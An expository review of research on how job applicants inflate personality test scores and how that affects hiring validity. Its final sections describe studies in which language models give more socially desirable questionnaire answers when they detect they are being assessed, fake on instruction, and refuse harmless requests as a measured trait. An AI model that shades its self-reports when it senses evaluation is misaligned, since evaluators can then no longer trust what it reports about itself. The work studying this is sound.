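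### Does faking well take intelligence?

If skill produces the factor, mental abilities should help people fake. Among the future teachers studied by Weissenbacher and colleagues, more intelligent applicants inflated two of their scores more, but only slightly. In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) argue that such research mostly measures how much people change their answers, and should also measure how good the changed answers are.

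That requires a standard for a good answer. Geiger and colleagues took theirs from O\*NET, an American database in which experienced workers rate the qualities that matter in their occupation. They asked 210 online participants to imagine applying for three dream jobs: pilot, tour guide, and television or radio announcer. The participants answered two questionnaires for each job, and the researchers compared their answers with the job's profile from the workers' ratings.

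They scored the comparison in two ways. *Elevation* is the distance between the person's average answer and the average of the ideal profile, so smaller is better. *Shape* is the correlation between the person's answers and the profile. Suppose the ideal answers to three items are 5, 4 and 3. Someone who answers 4, 3 and 2 has a perfect shape, because the order and spacing are right, but her average is one point too low. Someone who answers 3, 4 and 5 has the right average, but the order is reversed, so the correlation is −1.

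Mental abilities predicted shape but not elevation. The coefficients for shape were 0.50 for crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge, measured with general knowledge questions), 0.32 for the ability to recognise emotions in faces, and 0.22 for general mental ability. Together these abilities explained 39% of the variation in shape and 2% of the variation in elevation.

The estimates are imprecise. The shape measure had a reliability of only 0.33, and the 95% interval for crystallized intelligence runs from 0.04 to 1.19. But the order of the abilities agrees with MacCann's experiment. Geiger and colleagues report that her students' faked scores correlated more strongly with intelligence than their honest scores did, and most strongly with crystallized intelligence.

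This is evidence that faking takes skill, but that skill may not be what produces an ideal-employee factor. Geiger and colleagues chose jobs for which some qualities matter much less than others, so that anyone who claimed every virtue would score badly on shape, the pattern of higher and lower answers. A broad common factor depends on some people raising many desirable answers together more than other people do. Knowledge helped participants decide which answers to raise most, but there is no sign that it helped them choose a better overall level for their answers. A skilled applicant might contribute less to a common factor than a naive one who claims to be good at everything.

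The study also suggests a gap in Klehe and colleagues' analysis, because their intelligence test consisted mainly of reasoning tasks, such as matrices and analogies, and did not test general knowledge. People who know more about working life may be better both at guessing what assessors want and at describing an ideal employee. If so, knowledge could account for part of what looks like a separate ability to identify criteria.

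### Do other people see it too?

Friends and colleagues should be able to see a person's real positivity, whereas a flattering self-image appears mainly in the person's own ratings. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009) used ratings of the same people by different raters to separate the two. Their model included a halo factor, which is a rater's tendency to judge someone favourably on every trait. It also included two higher-order factors, alpha and beta, that each cover only some of the Big Five. Alpha links agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and beta links extraversion and openness.

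Different raters agreed moderately about alpha and beta, but halo was mostly unique to each rater. Halo in self-ratings also correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias. These results support the explanation that the factor reflects a flattering self-image. But halo was also closely related to self-esteem, so Anusic and colleagues thought it was more than a rating error. People who like themselves may describe themselves too favourably and still differ from others in how they feel and act.

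Chen and colleagues initially found that other people's ratings agree to some degree with the evaluative factor, which suggests that it reflects a real difference between people. Anglim and colleagues explain that how much self-ratings agree with ratings by others depends greatly on how a model separates social desirability from the traits. Suppose someone is kind, diligent and calm. A model can attribute her good ratings to three separate traits or to one common factor, and her friends' agreement counts as evidence for the factor only if the model attributes them to the common factor. Agreement may also come from bias, since friends tend to flatter one another. The work on ratings by others therefore makes it unlikely that the factor consists entirely of traits everyone can see, but it does not settle how much of the factor they can see.

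College grades provide a check that doesn't depend on students' opinions of themselves or their friends' opinions of them. Biderman and colleagues compared official grade records with questionnaire answers from three groups of 1,377, 763 and 916 students. Each group took a different questionnaire, with nothing at stake. Their model separated the evaluative factor from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The evaluative factor correlated with grades at 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20. A year earlier, the same four researchers reported that people who scored higher on the general factor had higher self-esteem and more positive feelings, and were less depressed.

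Students can't earn better grades by flattering themselves on a research questionnaire, so the factor must be connected with something outside it. But the connection is weak, because a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in grades. Good grades may also have given students good reason to describe themselves favourably. The records covered all of a student's grades up to the end of the semester in which she answered the questionnaire, so she had already received many of them.

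### Consequences for the general factor of personality

The evidence best fits a mixture. People seem to differ in how favourably they see themselves even when nothing is at stake, and their answers become more favourable when they want a job. Deceit probably contributes to that increase, but so may skill at reading what is wanted and picturing how one behaves at work. No study has measured how much each contributes in the same applicants.

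This weakens the case for a general factor of personality, a single trait above all the others. The main evidence for it is that the broad traits correlate, but they would also correlate if people responded to how good each item looks. Anglim and colleagues cite an analysis by Biderman and others (2011) in which adding an evaluative factor at the item level reduced the correlations among the Big Five almost to zero. The method itself produces part of that reduction, but the result shows that a model can reproduce the answers without a further trait above the five.

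The factor also changes with the questionnaire. In Biderman and colleagues' student data, conscientiousness was the scale most closely related to the factor on two Big Five questionnaires, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.74. On the HEXACO, extraversion was the most closely related, at 0.66, while conscientiousness correlated with the factor at only 0.42. A trait that governed the whole of personality should not depend so much on which questions a test contains.

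The research does not show that the general factor is merely faking, since the factor appears in students who have nothing to gain and is related to their grades and feelings. The research also does not confirm Hengartner and colleagues' view that the factor is social effectiveness. Klehe and colleagues' high scorers were better at seeing what assessors wanted and did better in group discussions and presentations, which fits that view. But a specific skill at reading situations would produce the same result, without any single trait that makes people kind, diligent and calm.

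The general factor is especially hard to interpret in data from job applications. Applicants score so much higher on the evaluative factor that a score that would be unusually high in a research study can be ordinary for an applicant, and it may reflect her wish for the job as much as her usual view of herself.

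## Does an ideal self-presentation predict conduct at work?

Employers use applicants' test answers mainly to predict their behavior at work. Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as job performance, and psychologists usually express it as a correlation. This correlation often changes little among applicants, whereas it would fall to about 0 if faking made the scores worthless. But faking can change who gets the job even when the correlation stays almost the same.

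### The same validity, different hires

Suppose ten candidates compete for two jobs, and the employer hires the two with the highest conscientiousness scores. Candidates D and E each add 9 points to their honest scores, and the rest answer honestly. The last column shows how well each candidate would perform if hired. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Honest score | Score as applicant | Performance (0 to 10) |
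|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 46 | 7 |
| B | 44 | 44 | 8 |
| C | 42 | 42 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 49 | 5 |
| E | 38 | 47 | 6 |
| F | 36 | 36 | 3 |
| G | 34 | 34 | 6 |
| H | 32 | 32 | 3 |
| I | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| J | 28 | 28 | 3 |

Faking leads the employer to hire worse performers, but a researcher who looked only at validity would miss this, because performance correlates at 0.33 with the honest scores and at 0.32 with the applicant scores. If the applicants had answered honestly, the employer would have hired A and B, whose performance averages 7.5. She instead hires D and E, who average 5.5, barely better than the 5 she could expect from choosing at random.

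The correlation holds up because it is calculated from all ten people. Eight of them haven't changed their scores, and D and E would perform slightly above average, so their higher scores roughly fit the overall pattern. But hiring depends only on the order at the top, where D and E displace the two best choices by exaggerating.

In *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) looked for this effect among applicants to a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. The jobs were mostly seasonal, such as housekeeper and front desk clerk. The 197 applicants and 73 incumbents answered a shortened Big Five questionnaire that included an impression management scale. Applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than the incumbents on that scale. The researchers called a score extreme if it was at least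 three standard deviations above the incumbents' average.

They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete answers by conscientiousness and worked out whom the firm would hire if it simply started at the top. (In reality it also used an ability test and an interview.)

| Share hired | Number hired | Number with extreme impression management | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 10% | 16 | 9 | 56% |
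| 20% | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 50% | 81 | 19 | 23% |
| 100% | 162 | 21 | 13% |

The more selective an employer is, the larger the share of its hires who probably exaggerated. When Rosse and colleagues subtracted each applicant's impression management score from their conscientiousness score, three of the seven extreme scorers dropped out of the top eight, and the applicant who had ranked 14th moved to first.

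These percentages probably overstate the problem, because such scales also pick up real virtue. The impression management scale's correlations with the six facets of conscientiousness averaged 0.43 among applicants and 0.23 even among incumbents, who had been promised that management would not see their answers. The most conscientious applicants would therefore have scored somewhat higher on the scale even if nobody had faked. The researchers also had no performance data, so we don't know whether the seven extreme scorers would have made bad housekeepers.

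### Does validity fall among real applicants?

The view that faking does not reduce validity long rested on studies that tried to correct for faking. Rosse and colleagues review several studies in which removing social desirability from the scores did not improve their prediction of performance, and several others in which it did. A 1996 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss found that social desirability scores were almost unrelated to job performance (0.01) and to counterproductive behaviour (−0.03), and modestly related to performance in training (0.19). But if social desirability scales don't measure faking well, we can learn little about faking from a correction that changes nothing.

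A more direct approach is to compare the validity of the same test among applicants and other people. Anglim and other colleagues did this in 2018 with the applicants and non-applicants they had followed up, who also reported in confidence how often they had helped beyond their duties and how often they had done things that harmed their employer or colleagues. In both groups, people who scored higher on honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness reported more helpful and less harmful behaviour. Validity was only slightly lower among the applicants.

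This is good evidence that applicants' scores still contain information. But the participants supplied both the test answers and the reports of their conduct. People who habitually think well of themselves will tend to claim conscientiousness on the test and good behaviour in the survey, which would keep the two correlated however they actually behave at work.

### It depends on how fakers perform

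The first model of inflation shows what decides the outcome. If x = t + f is a person's honest score plus the amount she adds, and *y* is her performance, with a variance of 1, the validity of the test is

Cor(x, y) = (Cov(t, y) + Cov(f, y)) / √Var(x)

Suppose honest scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.25 with performance. Half the applicants add 1 point by faking, regardless of their honest score, so faking has a variance of 0.25 and the observed scores have a variance of 1.25. If faking is unrelated to performance, validity falls only from 0.25 to 0.25 / √1.25, or 0.22. Validity falls to 0.13 if faking correlates at −0.2 with performance, but rises to 0.31 if the correlation is 0.2. A correlation of 0.06 is enough to keep validity at 0.25.

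Komar, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Faking and the Validity of Conscientiousness*, explored this more thoroughly by simulating 4,500 combinations of six conditions:

- how much people fake
- what proportion of them do
- how much the amount varies between them
- how faking relates to conscientiousness
- how faking relates to performance
- what share of applicants the employer hires

All six affected validity, most strongly the relationship between faking and performance, the proportion of fakers and the amount of faking. Komar, Brown and colleagues (2007) had earlier reported in a conference presentation, *The Validity of Conscientiousness in the Presence of Faking*, that even the direction of the effect depended on the combination of conditions.

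A simulation can't show which combination describes real applicants, so we need to know how people who fake perform at work. Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014), in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures, Hiring Decisions*, tested 162 people when they applied for jobs in pharmaceutical sales and again after the company had hired them. They compared the two sets of answers and classified about half of the people as having faked on at least one scale. They then collected results from the end of sales training and sales figures from five months later, and found that fakers performed worse than non-fakers.

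This is some of the most relevant evidence available because it concerns real applicants and includes sales records, but it doesn't show that dishonest people make poor salespeople. Everyone in the sample had been hired, and if the test influenced who got in, someone who had to exaggerate to reach the required score probably had less of the relevant trait than someone who reached it honestly. This is why D and E perform worse than A and B, even if we don't assume that faking is itself a sign of a bad employee. A person whose new job had started badly might also have described herself less favourably on the second test and so been counted as a faker.

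Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2015) found that people who faked more received better ratings from their supervisors. They studied a small sample of 92 people and measured faking as the difference between a person's scores in a simulated application and their honest scores. Carver, McCurrach and Goffin, in *Should Faking Ability on Pre-Employment Tests Be Reviled or Revered*, also used a simulated test, with 347 working people. Those who were better at faking had more of the qualities that organisations value and fewer of those they dislike.

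These results may be compatible with those of Donovan and colleagues. Simulations mostly measure how well people can fake, while real applicants also differ in whether they are willing to mislead an employer and whether they need to. Skill at faking could therefore be associated with better work even if actual faking is associated with worse work.

The job probably matters too. Rosse and colleagues suggest that knowing what people want to hear may help in brief encounters with customers, where an employee has to seem pleased to see everyone. The same tendency would be dangerous in an auditor or a bank examiner, who has to give the correct answer even when people would prefer a different one.

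### Scoring the match with an ideal employee

Marcus and colleagues (2019) tried to turn self-presentation into a useful predictor. They see selection as a social game in which applicants are told to answer honestly and that there are no wrong answers, but know that some answers are more likely to get them the job. They therefore score the same answers twice, once for traits in the usual way and once for how closely the answers match what an employer wants.

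They call this additional score the Ideal Employee Coefficient and compute it in four steps:

1. A few people with experience of recruiting answer the test as they think an ideal employee should.
2. The researchers drop any recruiter whose answers differ greatly from the others', and any item on which the recruiters disagree too much.
3. They take the median of the remaining answers to each item. These medians form the ideal profile.
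4. They correlate each applicant's answers with the profile, item by item. This correlation is her coefficient.

Suppose the ideal answers on a five-point scale are 5 for "Am always prepared", 5 for "Take time out for others", 3 for "I am talkative" and 1 for "Leave my belongings around". An applicant who answers 4, 4, 3 and 2 gets a coefficient of 1, because her answers follow the same pattern as the ideal ones, though they are less extreme. An applicant who answers 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets only 0.87, because she claims to be more talkative than the recruiters want.

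Like Geiger and colleagues' *shape*, the coefficient is higher for people who know which answers to raise, but it doesn't measure how far they raise their answers overall. Marcus and colleagues named it after Schmit and Ryan's ideal-employee factor, but the two can differ because recruiters set the standard for the coefficient.

#### German employees and apprentices

Marcus and colleagues first used data from a German integrity test, which contains direct questions about honesty as well as personality items. In one sample, 174 employees of a retail chain and a manufacturer answered it as if they were applying for the jobs they already held. In another, 272 apprentices, mostly in food retail, answered honestly at school, and supervisors rated the work of 170 of them. Seven recruiters supplied the ideal profile. The researchers excluded an eighth recruiter who had not followed the instructions.

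| Correlation | Employees answering as applicants | Apprentices answering honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient and job performance | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Integrity score (direct questions) and job performance | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Integrity score (personality items) and job performance | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Coefficient and intelligence | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The ordinary integrity scores predicted performance about equally well in both groups, which fits the finding that self-presentation does little damage to validity. Among the employees, the coefficient predicted performance better than either integrity score. When the researchers added it to a model with the integrity scores and intelligence, it explained a further 4.4% of the variation in the employees' performance.

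If the coefficient measures skill at self-presentation, it should predict performance mainly when people are trying to impress someone. The difference between 0.28 and 0.19 fits this prediction but could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19). The link with intelligence is stronger evidence, because it appeared only among people acting as applicants. The apprentices varied less in intelligence, which tends to weaken correlations, but correcting for this would raise their correlation only from 0.04 to about 0.07. However, the two groups differed in age as well as in their instructions, with the apprentices averaging 18 and most of the employees over 25.

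#### Israeli soldiers applying to become officers

The larger study used real applicants, 15,629 soldiers who had completed a 255-item Big Five questionnaire for the Israel Defense Forces when applying for promotion to officer ranks. Five of the army's recruitment experts supplied the ideal profile. The researchers also had up to three measures of performance for between 1,904 and 2,693 of the soldiers: ratings by fellow trainees at the end of officer training, an overall training score, and ratings by supervisors a year later.

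| Outcome | Correlation with conscientiousness | Correlation with the coefficient | Extra variation the coefficient explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by fellow trainees | −0.03 | 0.08 | 2.0% |
| Ratings by supervisors | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.0% |
| Training score | 0.00 | 0.15 | 3.8% |

The last column shows what the coefficient adds to a model that already includes the Big Five and a social desirability scale. The coefficient predicted every outcome, but weakly. Even for the training score, the correlation was 0.15, so the coefficient alone accounted for only about 2% of the variation. It looks good by comparison partly because the ordinary trait scores predicted almost nothing. Selection probably reduced the correlations somewhat, because the soldiers the army had selected for training had higher coefficients than the rest (*d* = 0.26).

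Marcus and colleagues also extracted the first component of the soldiers' answers, which is the closest thing in these data to an ideal-employee factor. It correlated with the coefficient at about 0.4 to 0.6. When they used both to predict performance, the coefficient kept most of its predictive value, while the component added nothing or predicted slightly worse performance. Soldiers who gave more favourable answers overall therefore did no better than others whose answers matched the profile equally well.

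Conscientiousness showed a similar pattern. When the model controlled for the coefficient, soldiers with higher conscientiousness scores had somewhat lower training scores, which Marcus and colleagues had not expected. A very high score combined with a mediocre match may often come from someone who claims every virtue without regard to what the army wants.

### Good ratings and good conduct

A supervisor's rating is an opinion, and an employee who knows how to impress a recruiter may also know how to impress her boss. The test would then predict her reputation and not necessarily her work. The same doubt applies to Klehe and colleagues' simulated selection process, where trained raters scored the exercises.

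The Israeli training score is less open to this objection, because about 87% of it came from objective assessments, such as navigation, shooting and military history. The coefficient predicted this score best. If it measured only charm, it should have predicted the ratings best, so it must be related to something besides making a good impression.

The coefficient may have predicted the soldiers' training score because it reflects intelligence. It correlated with intelligence among the German employees, and clever soldiers would presumably find it easier to learn navigation and military history. Marcus and colleagues included intelligence in their analysis of the Germans but not of the Israelis, so they can't rule out that an ordinary ability test would have predicted the training score as well or better.

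Training scores also don't measure everyday conduct, because trainees, like applicants, know they are being assessed. A gap between self-presentation and conduct would matter most for behavior an employer can't easily see, such as theft or skipped safety checks. Donovan and colleagues' sales figures show results, but not how the salespeople obtained them, and Anglim and colleagues' participants reported their own misconduct. The research gives some support to the idea that people whose answers match an employer's ideal tend to do well under assessment, but it offers little evidence about how they behave when nobody is checking.

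### Forced choice as a remedy

Forced-choice tests are designed to prevent inflation instead of making use of it. Respondents choose which statement in a small group describes them best or worst. The statements in each group reflect different traits but look about equally good. An applicant might have to choose between "Am always prepared" and "Take time out for others". She can't claim both, and if neither looks better, she has no reason to lie about which fits her more.

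Forced-choice tests are also a check on the explanation for score inflation. If applicants raise their scores by picking the answer that looks best, making the options equally desirable should remove most of the increase. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) combined 82 samples totaling 106,266 people. The table compares its results for real applicants with the averages it gives for ordinary tests, all in Cohen's *d*.

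| Trait | Ordinary tests | Forced-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.06 |

The increase disappeared on four traits but hardly changed on conscientiousness. (Correcting for measurement error raises the forced-choice figure for conscientiousness to 0.43.) The increase on conscientiousness probably persisted because test writers match statements on how good they look in general, while applicants care about how good the statements look to an employer. "Take time out for others" may be just as admirable as "Am always prepared", but an applicant may suspect that the employer would prefer the second. Hughes and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since close matching did not remove such differences between jobs.

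Martínez and Salgado conclude that quasi-ipsative tests, in which a high score on one trait only partly limits the others, are the hardest to fake. The conscientiousness results support this when researchers tested the same people with and without instructions to fake: scores rose by 0.41 on quasi-ipsative tests and by 1.08 on fully ipsative ones, in which the scores always add up to the same total. Among real applicants, however, the increase was larger on quasi-ipsative tests (0.35) than on fully ipsative ones (0.15). The applicant figures are also less reliable than the total of about 95,000 people in the conscientiousness analysis suggests, because about 94,000 of them came from nine quasi-ipsative samples and only 912 from five fully ipsative ones.

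### Why the scoring lowers correlations

The scoring of many forced-choice tests lowers the correlations between traits by itself. If the correlations vanish when the statements are matched for desirability, the scoring may be the reason, so the result doesn't establish that an ideal-employee factor caused them.

Suppose a respondent ranks five statements, one for each of the Big Five, and earns 5 points for the trait she ranks highest, 4 for the next, and so on down to 1. Each group of statements adds up to 15 points however she ranks them, so everyone who completes twenty groups gets a total of 300. An applicant can raise her conscientiousness score only by taking points away from other traits.

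Since the total is the same for everybody, its variance is 0. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them. If *k* traits each have variance *v* and their average correlation is *r*, then

kv + k(k − 1)rv = 0, so r = −1 / (k − 1)

With five traits, the average correlation between their scores has to be −0.25, even if the traits really correlate at 0.23, and whether or not anyone fakes. A factor on which all five traits load positively would require positive correlations between the scores, so it cannot appear. Its absence is therefore no evidence that the matched statements have stopped people from presenting themselves as ideal employees.

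The same constraint affects the averages. Applicants may have scored 0.21 lower on openness simply because some chose conscientious statements over imaginative ones, without claiming to be less imaginative. The constraint is weaker in quasi-ipsative tests because their totals can vary, but a gain on one trait may still involve some loss on another.

Some statistical models try to remove the dependence between scores by estimating the traits from the pattern of choices. The results are mixed. Martínez and Salgado cite one comparison in which such a model raised validity by 0.09 on average, but also a small meta-analysis of 611 people in which simple scores had a validity of 0.38 and model-based scores had no validity.

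They also report that, in earlier meta-analyses, quasi-ipsative tests predicted job performance better than ordinary tests did. This suggests that most of what applicants add to their scores makes those scores less predictive, though the forced-choice format may also help by removing response styles. Marcus and colleagues' Israeli data are consistent with this. Answering favourably across the board did not predict how well the soldiers did, and only a close match with the recruiters' profile did.

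## Do language models answer personality questionnaires as applicants do?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To give a model a personality questionnaire, researchers send it a prompt, which is an input text containing a statement, a rating scale and an instruction to reply with only a number. They then score the numbers as they would a person's. A model has no job to gain, so it can resemble applicants only in its pattern of answers, which might become more favourable when the prompt looks like an assessment.

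Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another, so researchers studying language models have to decide what counts as a respondent. They may compare different models, have one model play many personas (descriptions of invented people), or run the same prompt repeatedly, since a model picks its words partly at random. The factors they find describe differences among the respondents they chose. If one model plays fifty people, diligence and calm may correlate because the texts it learned from often describe diligent people as calm. That correlation doesn't show that models with more diligent self-descriptions also have calmer ones.

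### More questions, more favourable answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report that models' answers shift in this way. The researchers gave eight models a 100-item IPIP questionnaire in batches of one to twenty questions. Each batch started a new conversation, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. They ran each version 30 times and compared batch sizes within each model. The table shows the results on the five-point scale for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The last column divides the change by the standard deviation of human scores.

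| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All eight models' scores moved towards the desirable ends of the traits. When prompts contained ten questions instead of one, the average shift ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Larger and more recent models generally shifted more.

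Salecha and colleagues think that the models respond to signs that they are being assessed. When shown five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. Longer batches might also produce more favourable answers for another reason, because each answer follows earlier ones in the same text and a favourable start may carry on. The researchers therefore also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers to single questions then became more favourable, by about as much as when it received five questions at once. This is the best evidence for their explanation, since the number of questions stayed the same.

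The shift remained after paraphrasing and reordering the questions. Rewording every item so that agreement indicated less of the trait reduced the shift from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The direction of the wording therefore matters a good deal, but a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain the whole shift.

GPT-4's largest shift is only 1.6 times its smallest, so its shifts are more like those of people told to fake than the uneven shifts of real applicants. Its answers resemble those of someone trying to look good in general more than those of someone seeking a particular job, which makes sense because the prompt mentioned no job.

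An equal shift on every trait doesn't by itself produce a common factor, because the correlations depend on how much the shift varies between models. Across the eight models, the standard deviation of the average shift was about 0.3. If each model moved by the same amount on every trait, this variation would add 0.3², or 0.09, to the covariance of each pair of desirable traits. Whether that is a large addition depends on how much the models differed before the shift. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlations.

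These models are now several generations old. The main tests of models from 2025 and 2026 either present one statement at a time or tell the model to make a good impression. They provide evidence about bias in newer models, but not about whether a longer questionnaire still makes the answers more favourable.

### Telling a model to make a good impression

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, adapted the instructed-faking experiment for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played the same 50 personas. The researchers gave every persona a target level on each of the Big Five and turned the levels into descriptions with words such as "extremely" and "a bit". They told the model to answer as that person, once honestly and once to give a really good impression.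 Each model is a separate experiment, and the variation comes from the personas.

Like Weissenbacher and colleagues in their study of future teachers, the researchers measured effects with d_z, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a more favourable score. Suppose three personas gain 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so d_z is 2. If all three had gained almost 1 point, with very little variation, d_z would be much larger. A high value can therefore mean a large change or a very uniform one, and uniform changes do little to make traits correlate.

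When the models rated 60 statements one by one, faking raised scores significantly in all 45 combinations of nine models and five traits. The researchers then arranged the same statements into 30 pairs to make a forced-choice test. Each pair covered two different traits, and the model marked on a seven-point scale which statement was more accurate. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. On this test, faking raised scores significantly in only 4 of the 45 combinations.

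The effect was not necessarily zero in the other 41, because with 50 personas and a correction for the many comparisons, d_z has to be around 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that some models still gave noticeably more favourable answers.

The scoring explains why matching works. The researchers assumed that each statement has a certain appeal, μ, which depends on the persona's level on the trait, and that the answer depends on the difference between the two statements:

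η = (μ₂ − μ₁) / √2

If the instruction to impress adds the same amount to both statements, that amount cancels out of the difference between them. This method also avoids the negative correlations that fixed totals produce. But the test can easily confuse a persona who really is high on both traits with one who is low on both. The first persona finds both statements appealing, so the difference between them may be no larger than it is for the second.

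This may be part of the drawback that the researchers found. They measured how well each format recovered the personas by correlating the target levels with the levels estimated from honest answers. The ordinary ratings often did better, although most of the correlations for the forced-choice test were at least 0.50. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the forced-choice test, because a model made only 30 choices but gave 60 ratings.

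The experiment shows that current models can produce a flattering version of almost any personality on request. Like studies of students told to fake, it doesn't show how favourably the models answer without that instruction.

### Do the Big Five appear in models' answers?

Before looking for an ideal-employee factor in models, we need to know whether their answers have the usual trait structure at all.

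Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The models received every item in a new conversation, and the units were the models themselves. The researchers wanted to separate the trait from a directional response bias, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says. They wrote an answer as

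x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait level, *b* is the bias and *e* is noise. The sign *k* is 1 for items where agreement indicates more of the trait and −1 for reversed items, where agreement indicates less. The average response is θ + *b* on the first kind of item and 2*m* − θ + *b* on the reversed kind. A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both.

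For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. Someone who answers 4 and 2 on a five-point scale has a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait level of 3, which is the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Among the people, the averages for the two kinds of item correlated negatively, from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait, while among the models they correlated positively, from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models answered all 300 items with the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them. The correlations were weaker among the ten proprietary models, which are generally the most capable, but still far from the strongly negative ones found among people.

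Such a bias can create a false common factor. If a proportion *p* of the items on each scale is reversed, the ordinary scale score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b

A bias toward higher numbers cancels out if half the items on each scale are reversed, but if none are, it affects every score in full. It then adds its variance to the covariance of every pair of traits, just as differences in faking do. A researcher could conclude that models that give more conscientious answers also give more agreeable ones, when those models merely choose higher numbers. Neuroticism scores would help reveal the mistake, because on a scale with few reversed items the bias would raise them along with scores on the desirable traits, whereas favourable answering would lower them.

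This statistical model counts favourable answering as part of the trait. An applicant who wants to look calm agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", which changes θ but not *b*. Differences in favourable answering between language models can therefore account for no more than the 10% to 19% not due to the bias. Meyer and colleagues also found that the language models' trait scores cluster near the midpoint, as GPT-4's mostly did in earlier results when it received one question at a time. This finding leaves open whether the models' answers would differ more in favourability on a longer test.

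The bias that Meyer and colleagues found also runs in both directions, so it isn't simply a tendency to please. It was lower in proprietary models than in open ones, whereas among the models Salecha and colleagues tested, the more recent ones generally answered more favourably. A more capable model may thus respond more to what a statement says, and so be better able to choose the answer that looks good.

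*ActTraitBench* (2026) describes similar problems with the structure reported by Sühr and colleagues (2025), who found that models often agree with statements that contradict each other. The models' answers also lacked measurement invariance, which means that they did not relate to traits in the same way as people's answers do. A score of 4 on extraversion may therefore not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

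The human pattern does appear when models answer on behalf of people. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models received individual people's Big Five answers and predicted how those people would answer other questionnaires. The correlations between scales in the predictions closely followed those in human data, with a linear fit explaining over 88% of the variation (R² > 0.88). The models' written reasoning suggests that they first turned the answers into a short description of the person and then used it to make their predictions. They have evidently learned which traits go together in people. This doesn't conflict with the results of Meyer and colleagues, whose units of analysis were models rather than people.

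*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to an ideal-employee pattern in Big Five answers. It compared six base models, which had only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three prompts and three levels of randomness. The assistants scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less.

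Han and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Among the assistants, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion, and fell with neuroticism. Among the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significantly linked to it. Desirable answers were therefore more closely correlated in the assistants. The fall with neuroticism suggests that a tendency to choose high numbers doesn't fully explain this pattern. But the analysis mixes differences between six models with differences between prompts and runs, and the researchers did not fit a common factor. The associations also mostly match those found in people, so the assistants' answers may equally reflect a more consistent portrait of a well-adjusted person.

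### A questionnaire written for models

Perhaps the Big Five fail because they are categories for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Of the items, 240 are statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible replies. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who registered the plan in advance and released the data.

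The respondents were 25 models from 17 developers, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. The factor analysis used the 240 statements and gave each model equal weight, so the factors mainly describe differences between models. It produced five factors, based on the 100 statements that fitted them best:

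- *Responsiveness* is adapting to the user, structuring the answer and engaging with the request.
- *Deference* is staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness* is caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
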